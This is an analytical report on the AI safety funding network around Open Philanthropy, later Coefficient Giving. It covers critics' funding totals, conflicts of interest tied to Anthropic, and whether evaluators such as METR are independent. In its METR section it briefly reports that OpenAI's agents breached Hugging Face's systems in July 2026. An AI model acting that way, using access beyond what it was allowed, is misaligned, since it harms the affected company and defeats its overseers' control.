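Even a perfect classification would not have settled the matter, because a list of grants omits the proposals a funder turned down or sent elsewhere. Muehlhauser himself disclosed that Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy "some time ago" that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He thought the critic had greatly exaggerated the extent of this, and said that Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such work to other donors. He thought the real shortage was of good proposals. So the critic was partly right about Good Ventures, but the spreadsheet could not have shown this, since it would have looked much the same if no conservative group had ever applied.

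The search also covered less than a year. Good Ventures gave $2.6 million in the year to June 2023 to the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, for a bipartisan commission on defence against biological threats. This is at most a partial counterexample, since the project was bipartisan and had nothing to do with AI. Horizon is also more bipartisan than its entry in a list of grants suggests. Cause IQ lists Michael Kratsios, the chief technology officer in Trump's first administration, as a board member. The critic still suspected that Horizon's funding would be at risk if the public came to associate it with the right, but not if the public came to associate it with the left, though nobody had evidence either way.

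### Publication after the renaming

In early November 2025, shortly before it changed its name, Open Philanthropy (2025) sent a newsletter that announced new grants by recipient and purpose. One was for Arcadia Impact to run a research fellowship on technical AI governance. The newsletter gave no amounts and directed readers to the grants page for details.

After the renaming, Coefficient Giving continued to publish its grants and work with its main donors. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles funders and advocacy groups, notes that Good Ventures was still making all its grants through Coefficient Giving in February 2026. Coefficient Giving's current policy, *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, says that each fund has its own database with the "vast majority" of its grants. Entries usually appear within a few months, unless a grantee wants to make its own announcement first.

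The change from "almost all" to "vast majority" is probably not meaningful. The exceptions are also much the same. Coefficient Giving may still withhold a grant if publication would make the grantee's work significantly less effective, especially in a sensitive political or legal environment, though it calls such cases rare. It is vaguer in its privacy policy, where it says only that it publishes "many grants".

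Splitting the database by fund could make it harder to follow one recipient. Open Philanthropy filed the 2022 fellowship grant under both AI and biosecurity, and a reader looking for every grant to a similar programme may now have to search more than one list.

A bigger change came a few months before the new name, when the organisation stopped writing summaries of new grants. From 2012 until the middle of 2025, it had published a page with a short summary for most grants, and those pages are still online. Database entries can still describe a grant's purpose, as the September 2025 entry for RAND's Canary project did, but the old pages often gave more detail. One disclosed that Matheny could spend the gift to RAND at his own discretion, and another listed 15 fellows and their hosts. Critics used both pages. Reporters looking into newer grants may find only a recipient, an amount and a line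 about the purpose.

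## How did critics turn grant records into a map of one network?

Politico followed Open Philanthropy's money to particular fellows and think tanks. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*, tried to add up all the money. Her maps cover hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk from AI and their donors. She put the total at about half a billion dollars in December 2023, over $1 billion in 2025 and $2.879 billion in October 2026.

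In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, cited her work to argue that rich donors had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. His argument is much weaker than her totals, which are mostly in the right range, although they don't all count the same thing.

### What a grant record contains

Each entry in Open Philanthropy's grants database gives the recipient, amount, date and focus area. "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" is the focus area for $4,132,488 in general support for the research group Epoch AI, $775,000 for a lab at the University of California, Berkeley, and $100,000 for a bootcamp there on "red-teaming", which means attacking AI systems to find their flaws. Anyone can find the grants listed under that focus area and add up the amounts.

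The label records why the funder paid, but it doesn't separate laboratory research from attempts to persuade the public. The entries also don't show what recipients went on to argue or whether they ever spoke to each other. On a map, each grant is a line from a funder to a recipient, so enough grants from one funder form a star with the funder in the middle, whether or not any of the recipients have ever met.

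People inside the field make maps in much the same way. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes an attempt that spring to find every organisation working on AI safety and estimate its staff and annual spending, "almost entirely from public information". So critics and insiders disagree about what the connections between organisations mean, but not really about the records.

### From half a billion to over $1 billion

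Weiss-Blatt's December 2023 total of half a billion dollars used publicly available data and is plausible. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, an academic chapter on these donors, Campos and Schiff put Open Philanthropy's grants in the field at $330 million by 2023. That would be about two-thirds of Weiss-Blatt's total, which fits their description of Open Philanthropy as the field's main grantmaker.

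The total then jumped, mostly because of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark co-founded and that received an early gift of $10 million from Elon Musk. In a post on X, preserved in a bookmark collection called *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt explained that two summaries, one of $500 million and one of $883 million, had both left out the institute's $665 million. She wrote that including it brought the totals closer to $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, and she settled on "over $1 Billion".

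The sum is correct, but it combines money that one group received with grants that other funders paid out. The $665 million is roughly what the institute received in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. A nonprofit can hold a gift like that for years.

The distinction was lost by the time the figure reached a wide audience. In the *Fortune* article *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) reported Weiss-Blatt's finding as more than $1 billion that donors had already spent on studying or reducing existential risk. The article named the donors as Dustin Moskovitz, Buterin, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

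The claim was probably true by then anyway. Coefficient Giving committed $519 million for 2024 and 2025, which, with the earlier $330 million, brought its total to $849 million by the end of 2025. For the claim to be true, all the other donors together needed to have given only about $150 million.

### The $2.879 billion

Weiss-Blatt's October 2026 total has five parts: about $2.034 billion for Coefficient Giving, $486.2 million for the Future of Life Institute and its related bodies, and $216 million, $112.4 million and $30 million for three other funders. She left out a further $868.4 million, which is more than the $844.6 million she counted for the other four parts combined. Including it would have raised the total by 30%, so the total depends heavily on decisions about what to include.

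Coefficient Giving accounts for 71% of the total. It is unlikely that all of its $2.034 billion was past spending. Taking away the $849 million to the end of 2025 leaves $1.185 billion, which would have to come almost entirely from the first nine or ten months of 2026. The funder expected to commit "over $1 billion" in the whole year. It had committed $352 million in August, and the published figures allow a rough division of the rest:

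| Part of the total | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, to 2023 | $330 million | Past grants |
| Coefficient Giving, 2024 and 2025 | $519 million | Past commitments |
| Coefficient Giving, August 2026 | $352 million | Recent commitments |
| Coefficient Giving, remainder | $833 million | A mixture of other 2026 commitments, projected ones and grants outside the funder's own AI totals |
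| Future of Life Institute and related bodies | $486 million | May include transfers between them |
| Three other funders | $358 million | Unclear |

If we generously assume that the three smaller sums are all past giving, about $1.56 billion of the total is reasonably firm. The other $1.32 billion, or 46%, could be partly projection or transfer.

The projected part is probably well below $833 million. The funder's forecast for 2026, minus what it committed in August, is about $650 million, and it must have committed some of that in the other months. The rest of the $833 million may be policy work that the funder's annual totals don't include. The $330 million may also omit some grants from late 2023.

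A good share of even the firm commitments was still unspent in October, because some of the grants run for two or three years.

Transfers are harder to measure. When a nonprofit gives money to a sister organisation, its tax return lists a grant, although nobody outside the group has received anything. If the sister organisation then gives the money to a university, its return lists another grant, and someone adding up both returns counts the same dollars twice. This can also happen between unrelated groups. Good Ventures funded Horizon, and Horizon gave about $240,000 to TechCongress, so adding up every grant by every body on a map counts that money once at each step.

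Transfers could account for none, some or all of the Future of Life Institute's $486.2 million. Removing the whole sum would still leave a total of $2.39 billion. The $486.2 million is lower than the $665 million Weiss-Blatt had earlier used for the institute. Cumulative spending can't shrink, so the two figures can't both measure it. The newer figure may well be the better one, since it is closer to what the institute could have paid out.

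A careful count would probably still exceed $1.5 billion, a substantial sum that came mostly from one couple. But a large part of the $2.879 billion is from 2026, so it can't have influenced the congressional debates of 2023 or public opinion in 2025.

### Larger totals from other critics

Other critics have used the same funder to reach much bigger totals. *The $43 Billion Machine*, from the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project, counts $5.9 billion that donors have "deployed" and $37.8 billion that they have publicly promised. About 86% of the headline figure has therefore not been spent. Much of that unspent money consists of pledges by Anthropic's founders to give away 80% of their wealth, and the value of those pledges depends on Anthropic's share price.

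The $5.9 billion includes $3.9 billion in grants by Coefficient Giving for all causes, including malaria nets and chicken welfare as well as AI policy. The group's press release described roughly the same total as money spent in support of Democrats and left-wing causes, although its own count of political donations is $611 million, about a tenth of the total. The *New York Post* used the figures in an article about "AI doomerism", and the blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the result deceptive, which seems fair. In July 2026, GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announced that Coefficient Giving had committed $1 billion to GiveWell's work on health in poor countries. The Bull Moose method would count that money as part of the AI network.

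Estimates of the funder's total giving vary widely. InfluenceWatch reports almost $1.2 billion for the organisation and its related bodies since they began. This is less than Weiss-Blatt counts for AI alone, perhaps because it leaves out grants that Good Ventures paid. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports $7 billion. Readers can't tell from a headline figure alone which legal bodies or causes it covers. Bass (2026) has since added a link to the map in the opposite direction, arguing that Anthropic's success finances its own evaluators.

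Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropy for climate change, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies that all donors gave $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security in 2024. Coefficient Giving's own commitments that year, $168 million, would be 22% to 37% of that total, compared with the 71% share on Weiss-Blatt's map. Including policy grants outside the $168 million would raise the share, as would the growth in its giving since then. Still, Coefficient Giving may have been less dominant in 2024 than the cumulative totals suggest.

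The climate comparison answers the complaint that AI safety has too much money. It is less useful against Raji's complaint about the balance of money within AI policy. One critic told Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* that the funding for AI policy fellows and staff was "overwhelmingly lopsided".

### Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks was a venture capitalist before he joined the White House, and he favours light regulation of AI. In his post on X in November 2025, he called the donors and their grantees the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and their grants "propaganda money". Roytburg reported that Sacks cited Weiss-Blatt's research and a poll in which 83% of people in China, but 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Sacks took the gap as evidence that the money had reshaped the American debate.

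The argument depends on the donors having spent the money, the money having paid for a campaign aimed at the public, and the campaign having lowered Americans' opinion of AI. Weiss-Blatt's total supports the first claim. It is little evidence for the second, because it combines grants for research and training with grants for communications. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote in his November 2024 post that most of its AI funding had gone to developing talent and producing basic knowledge, not to advocating specific measures. He had an interest in saying so, but the grants to Epoch AI and the Berkeley lab fit his description better than Sacks's.

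Muehlhauser, who posts online as lukeprog, has also said that most of the concrete progress on the worst AI risks, including export controls on chips, came from dozens of people working mostly behind the scenes for years, "not from splashy public communications". This is awkward for Sacks, who thinks the donors bought a global publicity campaign. It doesn't help Open Philanthropy's defenders either, because quiet work by a few dozen specialists is what the critics in Politico's coverage were worried about.

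The third step is the weakest. Two percentages from a single poll can't show that opinion changed. Sacks would need to compare American opinion before and after the spending, ideally alongside opinion in a similar country where the donors spent little. China is a poor comparison because its media, politics and recent economic growth differ from those of the United States, and any of these could affect how people feel about a new technology.

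Two months later, Sacks weakened his own case by saying at the World Economic Forum in Davos that optimism about AI was "a lot lower" in Western countries generally, according to Fortune (2026). If so, American donors explain less of the gap. Sacks could cite Bordelon's report that researchers linked to effective altruism largely dominated Britain's work on regulating advanced AI, but that would only show influence over British officials, not over the public in Britain or other Western countries.

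Weiss-Blatt's own newsletter also does little to support Sacks's argument. Reletter's *AI PANIC*, a directory page for the newsletter, includes her summary of a study under a headline saying that AI doomsday warnings neither concern nor mobilise the public. She wrote there that years of "human extinction" narratives had failed to resonate. Sacks used her total as evidence of a successful campaign, but she thought the campaign's main message had failed. She also described a shift in the campaigners' messaging, and warnings about other harms may have worked better, so Sacks could make a narrower claim about those warnings. He would then have to show that donor-funded messaging caused people to worry about those harms.

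Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told *Fortune* that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, rather than the dangers the billionaires talk about. He didn't cite a survey, but his claim agrees with the study in Weiss-Blatt's newsletter. People can also learn about homework cheating and layoffs from sources that philanthropists don't fund.

Later events support this. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) described an online panic after "millions discovered" that leading researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction. A resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, triggered the panic. If millions of people were hearing about the debate for the first time, a billion-dollar campaign had not reached them by the previous November. Extinction warnings may matter more to public opinion from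 now on, but they can't explain a poll taken before most people had noticed them.

By April 2026 Sacks had left the White House job and started a political fundraising group on AI, but he was still blaming the "Complex" for the public's negative view of AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Coefficient Giving declined to comment. In November, as Open Philanthropy, it had answered that AI has enormous potential but poses "unprecedented risks", that leaders across the political spectrum agree, and that it supports nonpartisan work on those risks. The spokesperson defended the funder's motives but, at least as *Fortune* quoted the statement, didn't dispute the $1 billion or give the figure that would have most damaged Sacks's case, which was how much of the funder's money went on public communications.

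### Coordination among the grantees

The critics quoted in Politico made a more modest claim than Sacks, and it holds up better. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Deborah Raji said of effective altruists in Washington that "they're so homogenous in their ideology" and therefore much more coordinated than the civil rights groups on the other side. On this view, people who share beliefs and a funder will tend to tell Congress similar things even if nobody gives them orders. Raji never suggested that money had changed the public's mind.

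Weiss-Blatt thinks the coordination is more deliberate, and calls the ecosystem "a top down one". Her best evidence is a grant whose stated purposes included making groups sound more alike. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, reported that the Future of Life Institute gave the Center for Humane Technology $500,000 for policy work and "messaging cohesion within the AI X-risk [existential risk] community". But this is a single grant, about a tenth of one per cent of what she counts for the institute's network, and it didn't come from Open Philanthropy. It also suggests that the messages weren't very cohesive beforehand.

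Weiss-Blatt's other evidence comes from older forum posts, mostly from 2011 to 2020, in which effective altruists discussed how to present the movement. She collected them in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about extinction from AI, argued in 2015 that existential risk "cannot be the public face" of the movement. The blogger Scott Alexander agreed that supporters should be fairly quiet about it in public. Weiss-Blatt concludes that the movement's leaders used global poverty to attract recruits whom they hoped to interest in AI later.

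The posts show influential people discussing a common public message, and some members were unhappy about it at the time. One, Jan Kulveit, wrote that the gap between the public material and what the core believed somewhat resembled "a conspiracy or a church". But the message they discussed was to talk less about AI and extinction, which counts against the idea of a campaign to frighten the public about AI. They hadn't agreed on a message either, since Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky, wasn't sure he was right and suggested talking more about causes such as biosecurity.

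Weiss-Blatt also found that one group, Stop AI, didn't fit the map. It blockaded OpenAI's offices under slogans such as "AI Will Kill Us All", and had four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers. She described it as loosely organised and volunteer-based, unlike the well-funded rest of the ecosystem. Some of the most extreme public warnings therefore came from people without the donors' money, and cutting off that money would not have stopped them.

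Adelstein replied to Weiss-Blatt that her map contains hundreds of separate organisations that use similar language but don't necessarily coordinate. He called the reality "more fragmented and less sinister". The number of organisations doesn't prove much by itself, because hundreds of them can still depend on one funder. He also argued, correctly, that a risk doesn't become less serious because some rich people believe in it. But that argument is about whether the grantees are right, and they could be right and still be a coordinated network.

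Muehlhauser offered better evidence against coordination. He wrote that Open Philanthropy's grantees disagree with each other very often and sometimes advocate nearly opposite policies. He said the organisation had also funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about fundamental premises, including whether AI poses catastrophic risks at all. The public record supports some of this. Open Philanthropy funded both RAND, where Jeff Alstott circulated a plan to license advanced AI, and Horizon, some of whose former fellows have published essays against heavy regulation.

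Campos and Schiff help explain how both sides can have a point. They report the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", with shared origins in a few organisations, blogs and philosophical ideas, but they also describe deep disagreements over what to do. Some donors and grantees think companies such as Anthropic reduce the danger because they take it seriously, while others think those companies are its main cause. Some want to use language models to automate safety research, and others want to halt development. People even disagree about whether Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 made the world more dangerous.

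So the grantees seem to agree on which problem matters but disagree about the remedy. Raji's objection was that this agreement pushed current harms down the agenda, whichever remedy won. The disagreement matters more to a senator choosing between a licensing scheme and a lighter rule. Muehlhauser's statement is therefore a good reply to the charge that Open Philanthropy dictates policy, but only a partial reply to Raji.

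Grantees may also face pressure that doesn't appear in any record. A critic within effective altruism, replying to Muehlhauser, offered the guess that publicly criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz could well hurt a group's chances of a grant, and that criticising Open Philanthropy carried a smaller risk. Campos and Schiff also argue that the funder's large and sustained giving let it express its strategic preferences and ideology through many channels. When one funder is that important, applicants have a reason to guess what it wants, whether or not it would punish them for guessing wrong.

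### Good Ventures and the political right

Muehlhauser disclosed that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He added that the boundaries were fuzzy and might shift.

Muehlhauser made the disclosure only after a reader pressed him. He had originally written that Open Philanthropy regularly recommended right-of-centre work "to several funders". The reader noticed that he hadn't mentioned Good Ventures, the largest funder by far, and asked whether the omission meant anything, which it did. The reader accepted that donors may decline to fund work that conflicts with their values, but thought that such an important funder should be open about it, because people choose careers on the assumption that money will be available. Somebody who knew that Good Ventures wouldn't support a certain kind of conservative policy work might decide to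 earn money and fund it instead, and would learn more from Muehlhauser's few sentences than from the whole database.

Muehlhauser and the critic who had replied to him disagreed about how much the preference mattered. The critic argued that outside donors turned down most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, so losing Good Ventures meant losing most of the money, and that this discouraged people from starting conservative groups. Muehlhauser answered that such work had consistently found funding. He blamed a shortage of good proposals and said his team had searched for them for years, with millions of dollars and perhaps tens of millions available. The critic suspected that the team didn't know most of the people who could do the work, partly because of its own earlier choices. Both accounts could be true, because a field with few conservatives will produce few conservative proposals,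 and Muehlhauser said that most people in AI policy were personally left of centre.

Good Ventures does pay for work that reaches Republicans. Muehlhauser cited the Horizon fellows and expected more such work after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2024. But Good Ventures' reservation was about advocacy, and placing a specialist in a Republican senator's office is different from funding an organisation that argues from conservative principles.

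Moskovitz's political giving makes conservatives more suspicious. The Bull Moose Project counts $135 million in political donations from him, all to Democrats. These are personal donations, not foundation grants, and they don't show that the foundation's AI grants serve the Democratic Party. The reservation about right-of-centre advocacy is better evidence of a political preference in the grantmaking. It also limits Muehlhauser's point about disagreement, because grantees can oppose one another on licensing or export controls and still come from a pool that excludes some people who would disagree with all of them.

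## Do published grants settle the conflict-of-interest charge?

Open Philanthropy published its 2017 grant of $30 million to OpenAI. Its grants database doesn't list Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic or the marriage between Anthropic's president and Open Philanthropy's former head, because neither is a grant. Yet both are much better evidence of a conflict of interest than the OpenAI grant.

Grant records show whom the funder pays. A conflict can also come from what the donor owns or whom the staff live with, and grant lists don't record either. Even a complete list would not settle the charge Tim Stretton made in 2023.

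Outsiders can struggle to tell what a donor owns, even when the company is famous. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* notes that in May 2025 Bloomberg stopped counting Moskovitz's shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, because recent filings no longer confirmed how many he had. Bloomberg's estimate of his wealth fell by about $18 billion. Anthropic was private until November 2026, so the public knew even less about who held its shares.

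### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Bordelon reported most of the known ties in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, and only one of them is a grant.

| Date | Tie | A grant? |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Sam Altman leads a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company | No |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy gives OpenAI $30 million | Yes |
| 2021 | Moskovitz joins a $124 million investment in Anthropic | No |
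| September 2023 | Jason Matheny of RAND joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | No |
| By October 2023 | Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy is one of Anthropic's four board members | No |
| By October 2023 | Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei | No |
| By February 2025 | Karnofsky works at Anthropic | No |
| Early 2025 | Moskovitz and Tuna transfer their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit | No |

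The ties to OpenAI are fairly weak. They show that the people involved knew each other well, but they don't give Moskovitz much reason to want OpenAI to make money. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, told Bordelon that the 2017 grant was "to support work on AI safety, not an equity investment", so the funder had no shares that would gain value if OpenAI succeeded. OpenAI was then a little-known nonprofit laboratory, as the Chronicle of Philanthropy recalls, and Moskovitz later fell out with its leaders as it became more of a business. Altman's investment in Asana gave Moskovitz no part of OpenAI. Asana and OpenAI also shared a board member, Adam D'Angelo, who had worked at Facebook.

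The ties to Anthropic are stronger. Muehlhauser ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, choosing which policy groups to fund, while he sat on the board of Anthropic, a company that AI rules would affect. Levine said Muehlhauser held no financial interest in Anthropic, but directors are supposed to look after their company whether or not they own shares.

Karnofsky was Open Philanthropy's chief executive before he became its director of AI strategy. While he and Daniela were engaged, they lived with her brother Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, Mathews (2025) reported in *Fortune*. The marriage also gave Karnofsky a financial interest in Anthropic. The company's seven co-founders, including Daniela Amodei, have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable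 windfall*. The 20% they keep would be worth $28 billion, or $4 billion each if they hold equal amounts.

Anthropic was worth far less in 2023, but Karnofsky's household already stood to gain from its success through his spouse's shares. Levine rejected the idea that money motivated anyone at Open Philanthropy, but outsiders can't check motives, and the household's financial interest is easier to establish. Karnofsky later left Open Philanthropy, which ended his conflict there, and by February 2025 he was a "member of technical staff" at Anthropic.

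Matheny became one of five members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to choose some of its directors. He joined after urging Congress to make AI companies report their training runs, and about a month before President Biden signed the order requiring it. RAND's spokesman told Bordelon that RAND had reviewed the post for conflicts and that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee". That answer covers money, but not the wish most trustees have to see their organisation do well.

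### Who holds the Anthropic shares?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) excerpted that day's *New York Times* article on Moskovitz. He and Tuna had moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it. The newspaper valued the stake at "billions of dollars". Levine, by then speaking for the couple, declined to name the nonprofit.

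The available figures don't confirm the obvious guess, which is Good Ventures. Its return for the year to June 2024, which ended before the transfer, lists total assets of $7.94 billion. Kindora, a website for people seeking grants, lists three newer, unlabeled totals for the foundation of $10.1 billion, $2.6 billion and $369.1 million. These are probably assets, income and spending for the year to June 2025, because $7.94 billion plus $2.6 billion minus $369 million is about $10.2 billion.

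The Anthropic shares could be part of that $2.6 billion. Ordinary gifts could also account for it, since Good Ventures received $1.9 billion in contributions in the year to June 2023 and $801 million the following year. The full return for the year to June 2025 should settle this, because a private foundation has to report its investments. If the shares went to another kind of charity, its return may show much less.

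Social media posts have been more definite. Kevin Bass (kevinnbass, 2026) wrote on X in September that the shares were in Good Ventures, had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months, and made up most of the foundation's portfolio. His figure is compatible with the newspaper's "billions", but neither the couple nor Coefficient Giving has confirmed any of his claims. His claim about the portfolio looks slightly too strong. If Good Ventures had $10.1 billion in June 2025, including $500 million in Anthropic shares that later rose to $7.7 billion, those shares would be about 45% of the total. They could be more than half if the foundation's other assets have since shrunk.

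### Does giving the gains away remove the conflict?

In 2023 Moskovitz promised that any returns from Anthropic "will be entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". He and Tuna then went further and gave the shares away before the company went public. Both steps are good evidence against the claim that the couple funds AI policy to get richer.

They are a weaker answer to the conflict-of-interest charge, because the philanthropic work can create an interest of its own. Suppose Bass is right that Good Ventures holds $7.7 billion in Anthropic shares. A law that halved Anthropic's value would cost the foundation $3.85 billion, about ten times its charitable spending in the year to June 2024. Nobody would lose personal wealth, but the foundation would have less money for malaria nets and AI fellowships. Grantmakers deciding which AI policy groups to support would have a reason to care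 about that loss, and committed effective altruists might care about it more than about their own savings.

A conflict of interest doesn't prove bias, and Moskovitz's public statements are evidence against it. He told the *New York Times* that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. He had been a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board, so he was criticizing a company he knew from the inside. Slowing down would probably also reduce the value of the shares.

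Donors can still benefit personally from giving shares away, because the gift can lower their taxes. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire* explains that founders who donate stock after their company goes public can deduct its full market value from their income and avoid tax on the gain. Moskovitz and Tuna gave earlier, while Anthropic was private, and there is no public record of what they deducted. Any deduction would depend on the shares' value when the couple gave them, so it wouldn't give them a reason to want a higher price now.

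Coefficient Giving has accepted the general point for its future investments. On 26 October 2026, Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced that the funder would from then on donate any equity it received from investing in AI and biosecurity companies, with the shares going immediately to the malaria charity. The stated purpose was to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work "credibly independent", so that by default neither it nor Good Ventures would keep a financial interest in the companies it funds. This goes further than Moskovitz's 2023 pledge, under which the gains would have returned to the funder.

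The commitment still leaves an indirect interest, though this is a much smaller conflict than owning the shares. The Against Malaria Foundation has been a grantee for 15 years, and in August Coefficient Giving (2026) gave it $212 million from Good Ventures, as part of the funder's largest grant. If the charity's AI shares do well, Coefficient Giving could give it less and spend the difference elsewhere. But the charity says it could use $4 billion to $5 billion of new funding over six years, so the shares would have to be worth a great deal before they replaced ordinary grants.

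The bigger limitation is that the policy applies "going forward", and the Anthropic shares had already gone to the unnamed nonprofit more than a year earlier. If that nonprofit pays for AI policy work, or takes Coefficient Giving's advice on grants, the old conflict may still exist out of public view. Levine could answer much of the charge by naming the nonprofit if it only funds unrelated work, such as buying malaria nets.

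### The charge against METR

METR is a nonprofit that tests how dangerous advanced AI models could be. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, "such as METR", the same kind of access as employees, so they could check whether the company kept its safety promises. Critics soon questioned METR's independence.

Bass argued that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" because it depends on donors who depend on Good Ventures, which in turn depends on Anthropic's share price. METR's head, posting as elizabethbarnes, had written that METR had never accepted payment from the leading AI companies for running evaluations. METR says that it is funded by donations and that the companies have given it access and tokens, meaning free use of their models. Free use of expensive models is a benefit, but it doesn't put METR on Anthropic's payroll.

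Bass also thought that many of METR's funders would collapse if Anthropic did. Good Ventures had $7.94 billion before the couple gave away any Anthropic shares, enough for 21 years at its spending rate then. Even if it gave $2 billion every year, the full amount Coefficient Giving expects to give away in 2026, the money would last nearly four years. A crash would hurt, but it would not immediately put METR out of business.

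The public record contains one likely link between Coefficient Giving and METR's work. In October 2024, METR announced support for a project called Canary from the Audacious Project, which gathers money from several large donors. Open Philanthropy's $10 million grant to RAND in September 2025 was also for a project called Canary, apparently the same one. The grant therefore appears to help pay for work that METR is involved in, though it doesn't show that METR received any of the money.

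Two days after Bass's post, SE Gyges (2026) made a better case, based on personal ties, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR had disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosted some of those employees. Under the rules for auditors, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to withdraw, and Gyges thought METR as a whole would probably fail the same test. Gyges also objected that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants.

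The last objection doesn't depend on funding. An evaluator with no friends at Anthropic and no connection to Moskovitz would still need Anthropic's permission to enter the building. Gyges answers Amodei's comparison with banking by pointing out that a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor.

In May 2026, METR published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk (METR, 2026). Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", which METR called a significant issue. METR added that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. This public criticism is some evidence against capture because it addressed the substance of Anthropic's case, but it is not conclusive, since an evaluator that wanted to look independent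 would also publish some criticism.

For its first report on risks inside the leading AI companies, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control. METR could therefore reach a conclusion that a company disliked, but the company could keep some of the supporting evidence private.

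If Coefficient Giving's grantees have an interest in Anthropic's success, that interest could also affect how they judge Anthropic's rivals. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. TNW reported that a scientist from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI with two METR researchers to investigate. Coefficient Giving had given Redwood its $36.6 million grant the previous November. There is no evidence that the investigators treated OpenAI unfairly, but OpenAI could have raised the same objection that critics raised about Anthropic.

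Anthropic's own standard, set out on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The company said it had started to give METR the promised access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Going by METR's account of its funding, it meets the financial conditions more easily than the operational one, since it can do little of this work without Anthropic's cooperation. The conditions also don't address the friendships METR had disclosed.

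Anthropic's other arrangements are more awkward. It is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic admitted, when it announced the arrangement, that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is probably too large to depend on one client, but METR still looks more financially independent because it takes no fee.

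In late November the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations, published an open letter asking AI companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, replied that many of the members had grown with funding from effective altruists and shared staff and advisers. The head of one member, Guidelight, had worked for OpenAI, CSET and Longview Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work. A METR board member had advised another evaluator, Transluce. Some overlap is normal in a small, new field, and experience at an AI company is useful for inspecting one. But because of the overlap, a second or third evaluator from the same circle may not add much independence.

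### The charge against Tarbell

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for reporting on AI and places fellows in newsrooms, including NBC News, Bloomberg and *The Guardian*. It gets a significant part of its money from Coefficient Giving, according to Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile commentary. The $7,600 refers to Tarbell's average payment per article, and its largest grants reach $20,000.

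Several critics linked Tarbell to Anthropic in September 2026. Bass wrote that the same donors were selling the public a problem through Tarbell and a solution through METR. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), in the *Washington Examiner*, reported that "allies" of the company backed organisations that warn about AI. In early October, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported that Tarbell would spend $10 million by the end of 2027 on grants to newsrooms and other reporting projects.

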